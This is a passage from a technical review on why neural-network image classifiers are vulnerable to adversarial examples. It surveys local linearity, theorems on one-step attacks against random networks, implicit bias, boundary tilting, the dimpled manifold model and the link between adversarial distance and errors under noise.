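| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.68 |

At a fixed slope, curvature in the loss brings the nearest mistake closer to the image, so straightening the loss helps. Reducing the slope helps a lot if the loss is straight but very little if it is curved. Saturated networks are an extreme case of the last row, because their loss is almost flat at the image but rises sharply nearby.

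Penalizing curvature also reduces the slope, so the experiments don't isolate curvature as cleanly as the formula does. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so even a perfectly linear classifier has a curved loss if its score is steep. Suppose a linear classifier with two classes labels an input correctly by a margin of 5. If an attacker can shift the score by 10, the loss rises by 5, while the linear approximation gives a rise of only 0.07. If the attacker can shift the score by only 1, the error of the approximation is below 0.005. A penalty on this error therefore discourages the steep linear scores that the 2014 paper warned about.

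Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this for cross-entropy. Up to the error of a quadratic approximation, the effect of the slope is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In one experiment, a network trained with a penalty only on $\gamma$, using two gradient steps per search, reached 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for adversarial training with two steps.

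Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can be nearly flat around each image and change quickly between images, which makes it locally linear but highly nonlinear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues recognized this in 2014 and called for models "whose behavior is more locally stable". That goal fits the later results, but their diagnosis that networks are "too linear" does not. A single gradient step is so damaging because the loss is steep in thousands of pixels at once and straight enough for the gradient to stay roughly accurate over the step. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable where the loss is curved, which is why PGD does so much more damage to them than FGSM.

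## Theorems on when one gradient step fools a network

Mathematicians can prove that in networks with random weights, the loss stays close enough to linear for one gradient step to work. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had calculated how large the gradients of such networks are, but not how far from the input the gradient stays accurate or how close the decision boundary lies. Work since 2020 answers both questions. A few of the theorems extend to trained networks, but outside those cases, researchers have to measure whether one step works.

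### A two-layer network with random weights

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\,\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

whose sign is the predicted class. The network has $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden units with the activation function $\psi$. The entries of each weight vector $w_\ell$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$, so the vector has a length of about 1. Each output weight $a_\ell$ is 1 or −1 at random. The input $x$ is any fixed vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, which means that a typical entry has a size of about 1.

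Each hidden unit then receives a Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 1. The output adds up $k$ terms with random signs, so the sum grows as $\sqrt{k}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ leaves a number of order 1. The gradient,

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi'(w_1 \cdot x)\,w_1 + \dots + a_k\,\psi'(w_k \cdot x)\,w_k}{\sqrt{k}},$$

has a length of order 1 for the same reason. With ReLUs, the typical output and the length of the gradient are both about 0.71.

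If $f$ were exactly linear, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary would be $|f(x)| / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2$, or about 1. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation's relative size is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 3.6% for MNIST, 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for ImageNet, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on $d$.

For a photograph whose typical pixel value is half the maximum, 0.26% of that value is a third of a grey level. The 2013 perturbations for AlexNet were about five times as large on average, but they had to produce one chosen label out of 1,000.

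### Why the gradient barely changes

This estimate holds only if $f$ is nearly linear over a distance of about 1. Bubeck and colleagues prove that it is nearly linear over any distance much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. For a smooth activation function, the curvature in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is

$$\frac{a_1\,\psi''(w_1 \cdot x)\,(w_1 \cdot u)^2 + \dots + a_k\,\psi''(w_k \cdot x)\,(w_k \cdot u)^2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

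Each $w_\ell \cdot u$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so its square is about $1/d$. The random signs again make the sum grow only as $\sqrt{k}$, which leaves a curvature of about $1/d$ in a typical direction. In the worst direction it can reach about $1/\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore changes by at most about $R/\sqrt{d}$ over a distance $R$. This change is negligible if $R$ is 1, but the function may be complicated at distances near $\sqrt{d}$.

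The proof ends with a simple inequality. Suppose the linear approximation predicts that a gradient step changes $f$ by $\eta$. The error is at most $|\eta|$ times the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of the step. If $f(x) = 0.7$, for example, an attacker could choose a step with a predicted change of −7. If the gradient changes by at most a tenth, the new output lies between −7.0 and −5.6, so its sign has flipped. The step's length is about 10, which is more than necessary but doesn't grow with $d$.

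A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so ReLU networks need a different argument. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only when units switch on or off, and a short step switches few of them. A step of length 1 in a fixed direction perpendicular to the input switches about 0.6% of the units when the input has as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, and about 0.08% when it has as many as an ImageNet photograph. The hard part of the proof is covering all directions at once, which is necessary because the attacker's direction depends on the weights.

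With ReLUs, a step along $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ also works. This direction is a universal perturbation, since only its sign depends on the input. It works because $\max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2$, so a random ReLU network contains an exactly linear part whose gradient points in this direction.

The researchers also tested the result on 100 random networks of each size, with 100 random inputs per network. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and hidden units, a gradient step flipped the sign every time. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, though deeper networks had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

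Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems "a theoretical confirmation" of the 2014 hypothesis. The attack is the L2 version of FGSM, and it works for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave: many tiny changes add up in a dot product. But the theorems are about random networks, whose labels are arbitrary. A random network's output is small compared with $\sqrt{d}$ because its weights are unrelated to the input, and training is supposed to relate them.

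### Wider, deeper and convolutional networks

The first theorem of this kind came from Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The proof shows that the gradient stays large near the input, but not that it keeps its direction, so the attacker has to follow it in many tiny steps. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the digits to a length of 28, so that $\lVert x \rVert_2/\sqrt{d}$ is 1, and found most adversarial examples within a few units of the original digit.

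*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks. The theorem requires the narrowest layer, which limits how many independent directions the later layers can receive, to be wider than some power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. In the proof, the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. No practical network comes close to satisfying this, so the theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit. The experiments by Bubeck and colleagues suggest that the effect appears at much smaller sizes.

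Bartlett and colleagues also prove that their result requires limited depth. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function. It then gives almost every input the same label, which makes it useless as a classifier but also means it has no adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. It fixes the parts of the random weights that determine the gradient and treats the rest as fresh random numbers. For two-layer networks, the activation function must be continuous, nonconstant and differentiable almost everywhere, and its derivative must be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial.

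Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves without using local linearity that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too. The argument is simplest for activation functions with $\psi(-z) = -\psi(z)$. The random first layer has no preferred direction, so applying the same rotation to the list of channel values at every position makes no difference on average. Negating an input negates the output, so exactly half of all rotated versions of an input get a positive output. In high dimensions, nearly every rotated version lies close to the boundary between the two halves, so the original input probably does too.

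This proof doesn't identify the direction in which an attacker should change the input. Its bound also depends on the number of channels per position, and a colour photograph has only three, too few for a useful guarantee.

Returning to local linearity, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that if most of an input's $N$ values are not close to zero, one gradient step of relative size about $1/\sqrt{N}$ fools a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. Usually, no perturbation of a smaller order would fool even a random linear function. The proof requires smooth activations, though they conjecture that the result also holds for ReLUs. The number of channels, including those of the input, must be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. Photographs don't meet this condition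 as their resolution increases, because they always have three channels.

The table summarizes the conditions. "Fixed" means that the number of layers stays the same as the number of inputs grows.

| Theorem | Random network | Width | Depth | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Fixed | Many tiny steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, smooth | Less than exponential in $d$ | Two layers | One step |
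| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | From about $d \log^2 d$ to $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | Two layers | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Narrowest layer above a power of the log of the widest | Fixed | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general | Growing with $d$, no upper limit | Two or more layers | One step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Channels grow faster than the log of the input size | Fixed | None given |
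| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth | Channels don't increase much between layers | Fixed | One step |

### Training can miss a robust network

Training changes the weights, so none of these theorems applies to a trained classifier. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir analyse trained two-layer ReLU networks of any width. They assume that training follows gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and ends with every training example classified correctly.

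Earlier work had shown which networks this process can reach. With the logistic loss, the weights $\theta$ grow forever, but their direction converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example.}$$

Training therefore tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Small weights mean a large distance between the examples and the boundary in a linear SVM, but they can mean a small distance in a network with a hidden layer.

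Suppose there are 2,500 training examples with 10,000 inputs each. The examples all have length 100 and are perpendicular to each other, and half belong to each class. One network that classifies them correctly has a single hidden unit per class, whose weight vector is the sum of the class's examples divided by 10,000. Another has a separate unit for each example, with a threshold that keeps the unit off unless the input is close to that example. Half the squared norm of the weights can be as low as about 0.7 for the first network but is about 2,500 for the second, so minimizing the norm strongly favours the first.

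The first network is far more fragile. An attacker can fool it with a perturbation of length just over 2, by subtracting a little of every example in the correct class and adding a little of every example in the other class. Fooling the second network takes a perturbation of length at least 50, because under any shorter one the correct unit stays on and all the others stay off.

Vardi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all examples have length $\sqrt{d}$ and no two are too similar, there is a network that withstands perturbations proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Under stricter conditions, every network that gradient flow can reach is vulnerable to a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. Each class must contain a fixed share of the examples, and $m$ can be at most

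$$\frac{d+1}{3\left(\max_{i \ne j} |x_i \cdot x_j| + 1\right)}.$$

This is a severe restriction. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, it allows at most 1,024 examples, even if all of them are perpendicular. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and they are far from perpendicular. A second version of the theorem limits only the number of examples with a score of exactly 1. In the researchers' experiments, the same perturbation also changed almost all labels when there were far more examples than inputs.

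The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so it is the same for every example apart from its sign. It depends only on the training data, so it transfers between all two-layer networks that gradient flow could produce from those data. If the two classes are the same size, it points along the difference between their average images. Tramèr and colleagues had already fooled MNIST classifiers by shifting digits in this direction.

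*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples and to training sets of any size above a minimum. The data form $k$ clusters around centres of length $\sqrt{d}$, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. With enough training examples, roughly as many as there are clusters, gradient flow finds a network that classifies new examples accurately. Perturbations much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$ still fool this network, although another two-layer network would withstand perturbations proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The same tendency towards small weights produces both the accuracy and the vulnerability, so the vulnerability isn't a result of overfitting.

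The clusters have to be few and nearly perpendicular. If $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each input, the condition is

$$k\left(\max_{i \ne j}|\mu_i \cdot \mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d + 1\right) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d + 1}{10}.$$

With as many input dimensions as CIFAR-10, perpendicular centres and very little noise ($\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$), the condition allows up to nine clusters. With $\sigma = 1$, even two clusters require about 1.4 million input dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may miss robust networks in many other cases.

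A different activation function can reverse the outcome. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal show that on similar clustered data, gradient flow can find a robust two-layer network if its units use a polynomial version of the ReLU.

### The Iowa theorem on feature compression

In February 2026, the University of Iowa (2026) announced that its researchers had found mathematical evidence for why "even the most advanced" AI systems are easy to trick. The underlying paper, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), develops the hypothesis that classifiers are fragile because they base their decisions on a compressed version of the input. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) had proposed this hypothesis in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*.

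The most instructive theorem concerns inputs of the form $x = Az$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ entries, each 1 or −1, and $A$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of standard Gaussian numbers. The label is the last entry of $z$. Changing only that entry moves the input by twice the last column of $A$, a distance of about $2\sqrt{d}$. Any two inputs with different labels are at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest valid input withstands perturbations proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

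Gao and colleagues compare the nearest-input classifier with a linear network that outputs exactly 1 or −1 for every valid input. Such a network must ignore the first $d-1$ entries of $z$, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to the first $d-1$ columns of $A$. Only the part of the last column perpendicular to the others can affect the output. This part has length about 1, however large $d$ is, and an attacker only has to cancel it. The linear network is therefore about $\sqrt{d}$ times as fragile as the nearest-input classifier.

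The researchers trained linear networks on such data with $d = 12$. In 18 runs that reached perfect training accuracy and had the predicted weight direction, the perturbation needed averaged 36% of the length of the last column, compared with the 33% predicted by the theory.

Gao and colleagues argue that linearity doesn't explain adversarial examples. In their setting, even the best classifier withstands far larger random perturbations than adversarial ones, so this gap can't distinguish a fragile classifier from a robust one. This is a fair objection to explanations that rely only on the gap. But their main theorems concern linear networks, which they compare with a robust nonlinear classifier. The fragility in these examples comes from requiring the classifier to be linear.

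Their theorem for nonlinear networks also relies on local linearity. It uses a first-order approximation near one input to show that an attacker needs only the part of the difference between two inputs that lies along the gradients of the two logits. If the gradients point in random directions, this part is about $\sqrt{d}$ times shorter than the whole difference. The theorem assumes random directions and doesn't show that training produces them.

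Experiments on trained networks give some support for this assumption, though the samples are very small. For four photographs of English springers, the perturbation that made an ImageNet network classify the dog as an Afghan hound was 6% to 8% as long as half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. The researchers' formula predicted 3% to 8%. For five MNIST digits, the figure ranged from 25% to 82%, so some of the digits were hardly fragile by this measure.

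The central quantity is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction from one class to the other. Tanay and Griffin had studied much the same angle in their SVMs, so the Iowa explanation is closer to their account of tilted boundaries than to a new one. According to the paper, the analysis still has to be extended to more general data, architectures and training methods. A student abstract by the same group has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

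### Which of the 2014 claims are proved

The theorems show that near-linearity in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples in large random networks of fixed depth. They cover fully connected networks with most common activation functions and convolutional networks with smooth ones. They don't cover trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and the experiments with iterative attacks suggest that they often don't.

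The claim about transfer has been proved only for two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly perpendicular examples or clusters. Random networks can't explain transfer, because two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a perturbation made for one affects the other no more than noise does. If models share adversarial examples, training must have given them something in common, as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed.

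No theorem shows that linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Without using linearity, Daniely's symmetry argument shows that they exist for random networks, and geometric results on high-dimensional data show the same for classifiers in general.

The theorems most weaken the claim that more nonlinear models would resist adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu's theorem applies even if every unit squares its input. A short step changes each unit's input so little that the curvature of the activation function hardly matters, and the sum over many units stays nearly linear. Strongly curved units are therefore not enough to protect a large random network. None of these theorems covers RBF units, which don't take a weighted sum of their inputs.

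## Explanations from the geometry of decision boundaries

The theorems on random networks apply to any input of the right length, whether or not it looks like a photograph, but another group of explanations depends on where real images lie. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and researchers often picture them as a curved sheet, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training makes the decision boundary separate the classes on this sheet but hardly constrains where it runs elsewhere, so the boundary may pass very close to the images.

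### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation of this type along with their objections to the linear one. The data can be pictured as a flat sheet, with a vertical wall dividing the two classes. If the wall tilts around the line where it meets the sheet, every label stays the same, but the wall comes closer to the data. Once the wall lies almost flat against the sheet, a tiny step off the sheet is enough to cross it.

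They measured the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector $b$ points from one average to the other. The deviation angle $\delta$ of another linear classifier, with weight vector $c$, is the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos\delta = \frac{b \cdot c}{\lVert b \rVert_2 \lVert c \rVert_2}.$$

If the boundary passes midway between the averages, its distance from each of them is proportional to $\cos\delta$. When $\delta$ is zero, the attacker has to move an image towards the other class's average. When $\delta$ is near 90°, a short step almost perpendicular to the line between the averages is enough to cross the boundary.

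The cost in accuracy depends on how much the data vary in the direction of the tilt. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with variance $v_1$ in one direction and a much smaller variance $v_2$ in another. If the weight vector turns from an angle $\theta_1$ to an angle $\theta_2$ away from the first direction, the share of labels that change is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_2}{v_1}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_2}{v_1}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

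In Tanay and Griffin's example, $v_1$ is 1, $v_2$ is one millionth, and the boundary tilts from 9° to 81°. This changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. Tilting it to 89.1° would change 2% of the labels and bring it about 63 times closer than at 9°.

Their SVM experiments on 3s and 7s, which used seven levels of regularisation, show when training produces such a tilt. At the strongest level, the deviation angle was about 4°. The test error was lowest at an intermediate level, so some tilt is useful. At the three weakest levels, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the weight vector turned towards directions in which the digits hardly vary. It never turned towards directions without any variation, since those can't help to fit the training data.

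Regularisation prevented the tilt only when the SVM used raw pixel values. When the researchers first normalised each pixel separately, the test error fell to 1.2% but the angle rose to about 86°. The largest weights were on pixels at the edge of the image, so an attacker could change the label without touching the digit. Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, gave an error of 1.5% and an angle of almost exactly 90°. A perturbation of about $10^{-18}$ then changed the label.

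Tilting adds to the linear explanation a reason why a classifier's score can be so small compared with the change an attacker can make to it. Tanay and Griffin present tilting as a replacement for that explanation, but every classifier in their experiments is linear, and the attacks work by adding up many small contributions, as in the 2014 argument.

The tilting explanation has less support for deep networks than for SVMs. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of tilting caused by overfitting, but they didn't test this. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. They confirmed this for small networks on two-dimensional data, but found only indirect support on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. On those datasets, adversarial examples for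 adversarially trained networks lay closer to the sheet of real images than those for ordinary networks.

### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

If the boundary lies close to the sheet, the shortest path across the boundary should lead off the sheet. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images whose sheet they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them by known amounts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image that this process could produce with the same letter and font. That nearest image was almost always the original, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the sheet. They got the same result on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the sheet from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

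This evidence is weaker than it seems, because almost any perturbation would look perpendicular to the sheet. With the letter and font fixed, the sheet has only six dimensions, while the images have 784 pixels, so even a random perturbation would have about 9% of its length along the sheet.

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples that stay on the sheet. For each class, they trained a network that turns an image into a short code and back, and they let the attacker change only the code. This produced realistic changes, such as an 8 without its tail, that still fooled the classifier. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones, which leave the sheet, and usually required a larger change to the image. Some weren't strictly on the sheet, because the learned decoders are imperfect. But the attack also worked on the font images, where the decoding is exact,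 so an adversarial example doesn't have to leave the sheet.

The researchers then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the test error fell, attacks on the sheet succeeded less often, which suggests that these attacks find the same mistakes a larger test set would reveal. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Measuring the average size of the perturbation needed on photographs of faces led to the same conclusion. The continued success of ordinary attacks counts against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting is the cause, because more training data should reduce overfitting.

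Stutz and colleagues say that the view that adversarial examples leave the data manifold has superseded the linear explanation. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two, because a linear classifier with a strongly tilted boundary also has adversarial examples in directions nearly perpendicular to the data.

### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a boundary that follows the whole sheet of images, instead of a tilted wall. They divide training into a clinging phase and a slower dimpling phase. During clinging, each misclassified image pulls the boundary towards itself, until the boundary is close to the sheet everywhere. During dimpling, the boundary develops shallow dents that take it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

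Shallow dents are easier to learn than deep ones, and they are enough if the network's score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. Training therefore favours a steep slope in that direction, so a short perpendicular step changes the label. The model also explains why perturbations look like noise instead of the target class. Images of the other class lie far away along the sheet, but the attacker moves off the sheet, and a perpendicular step spreads tiny changes over all the pixels.

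Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane or on a flat sheet in three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which dropped during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But this distance was already small before training, as the theorems on random networks suggest, so clinging could reduce it only a little.

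They also used an autoencoder to estimate the sheet and split PGD perturbations into a part along it and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label. The part along the sheet had little effect but was easier to interpret, and in one case it began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2. Attacks confined to the sheet needed much larger changes than attacks confined to the perpendicular directions.

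These experiments lack a control. According to Shamir and colleagues, the sheet in typical autoencoders has between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, only 10% to 32% of its length would lie along the sheet, and an attack confined to the sheet would need a perturbation 3 to 10 times as large as an unrestricted attack. Repeating the experiments with random subspaces of the same dimension would show whether the real sheet matters. The recognizable changes along the sheet are better evidence, because a random subspace would be unlikely to produce them.

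In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue more broadly that theories tracing adversarial examples to inputs off the manifold can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues themselves name transfer as the main open problem, and hope that the shared shape of the image sheet will help to explain it.

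The dimpled manifold model is compatible with a local version of the linear explanation, since it requires a score that rises steeply and steadily over a short distance. It adds a cause for the steepness, which is training. In a later theorem by Melamed and colleagues, the steepness comes instead from the random starting weights.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, explains adversarial examples without assuming any particular kind of network. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper. It introduces a dataset of points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The manifold is known exactly, and a perfect classifier exists.

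In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so the correct label never changed. Starting from typical points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

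A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. To keep errors as far as possible from the other points, a classifier should collect them all in a cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, and a cap with 1% of it starts at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is therefore close to the cap.

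For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.10. Doubling this distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained three architectures on datasets of various sizes, and the measured distances were all close to the theoretical maximum.

One of the three was a network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which suits the task. The network is perfect if the ellipsoid's 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, more than 300 coefficients were outside the range. The network still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the wrong coefficients averaged out, but the attack found adversarial examples. Even when the network started from a perfect solution, training soon introduced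 adversarial examples, because training lowers the average loss and not the worst case.

On this dataset, a network can be highly nonlinear and still have adversarial examples, and neither linearity nor high dimension makes them unavoidable. The adversarial examples follow from a small error rate in a high-dimensional space. The spheres are an unusual test, though. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that produces a robust classifier for them, but reports that the nearest-neighbour method fails on the outer sphere because points there are generally closer to the inner sphere than to each other.

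The bound doesn't carry over to MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of only 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can be far from most digits if they lie at the end of a direction with large variation. The errors of real networks aren't located there, and the theorem can't explain why. Adversarial training could therefore improve robustness without reducing the ordinary error rate.

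### Predicting adversarial distance from errors under noise

Gilmer and others at Google Brain obtained a more useful relation by considering errors on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat decision boundary at a distance $d$ from an image. If every pixel value gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise along the line perpendicular to the boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy image is misclassified if this one component exceeds $d$. If that happens with probability $\mu$, the distance must be

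$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away from the image. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels $n$, but the typical L2 norm of the noise, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, grows with $n$.

| Input | $n$ | Typical noise | Distance to boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
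| Three pixels | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 2.8 | 0.23 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

A network can therefore classify 99% of noisy images correctly and still misclassify an image that is much closer to the original than the noisy ones are. This explains much of the puzzle Szegedy and colleagues raised when they found that large random noise was nearly harmless.

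Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest mistake. For most images, the distance to that mistake was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one example, they added noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ to copies of a panda photograph, and the network classified 0.1% of them as miniature poodles. The formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of about 0.25, and a targeted attack found one at 0.19. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an indri, a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the predicted distance to one wrong class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest mistake.

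They also applied a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. For a given error rate under noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary achieves this maximum, so by this measure no other shape is more robust. The five networks they tested were close to the maximum. The theorem doesn't apply to the distance from the clean image, which an ordinary attack depends on.

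If adversarial examples and errors under noise are connected, reducing one should reduce the other. Adversarial training made networks more accurate under noise, and training on noise made them moderately more robust to attack. Several defences that rely on gradient masking did not improve accuracy under noise. The exception to the connection was the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which became robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate under noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's decision boundary being far from flat.

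Their account includes the linear explanation. The $\sqrt{n}$ advantage over random noise is the same as in the 2014 argument, now measured with the L2 norm, and the prediction works because the boundary is nearly flat at the relevant scale. But the formula only relates vulnerability to adversarial examples to errors under noise. It doesn't explain why networks make those errors, and training on noise doesn't easily remove them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but 77.5% accurate on noisy test images.

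### How much of the image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole region that a network assigns to a class, which they define as all images for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the class's probability, clip the pixel values to the valid range, and stop once the probability exceeds 0.9.

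They measured the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The first measure equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are the same and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. Variances of 4, 1 and 1, for example, give (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which are nearly equal in high dimensions.

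For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. The nearest-neighbour measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results, even for a prompt of random letters.

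Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of the image space that every image must be close to it. To illustrate this, they model the region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With $D = 3{,}072$, it is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for one with 3,060 dimensions. The second term is the remaining gap in the other directions. Overall, the researchers put the squared distance at about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and 50 for full-dimensional ones.

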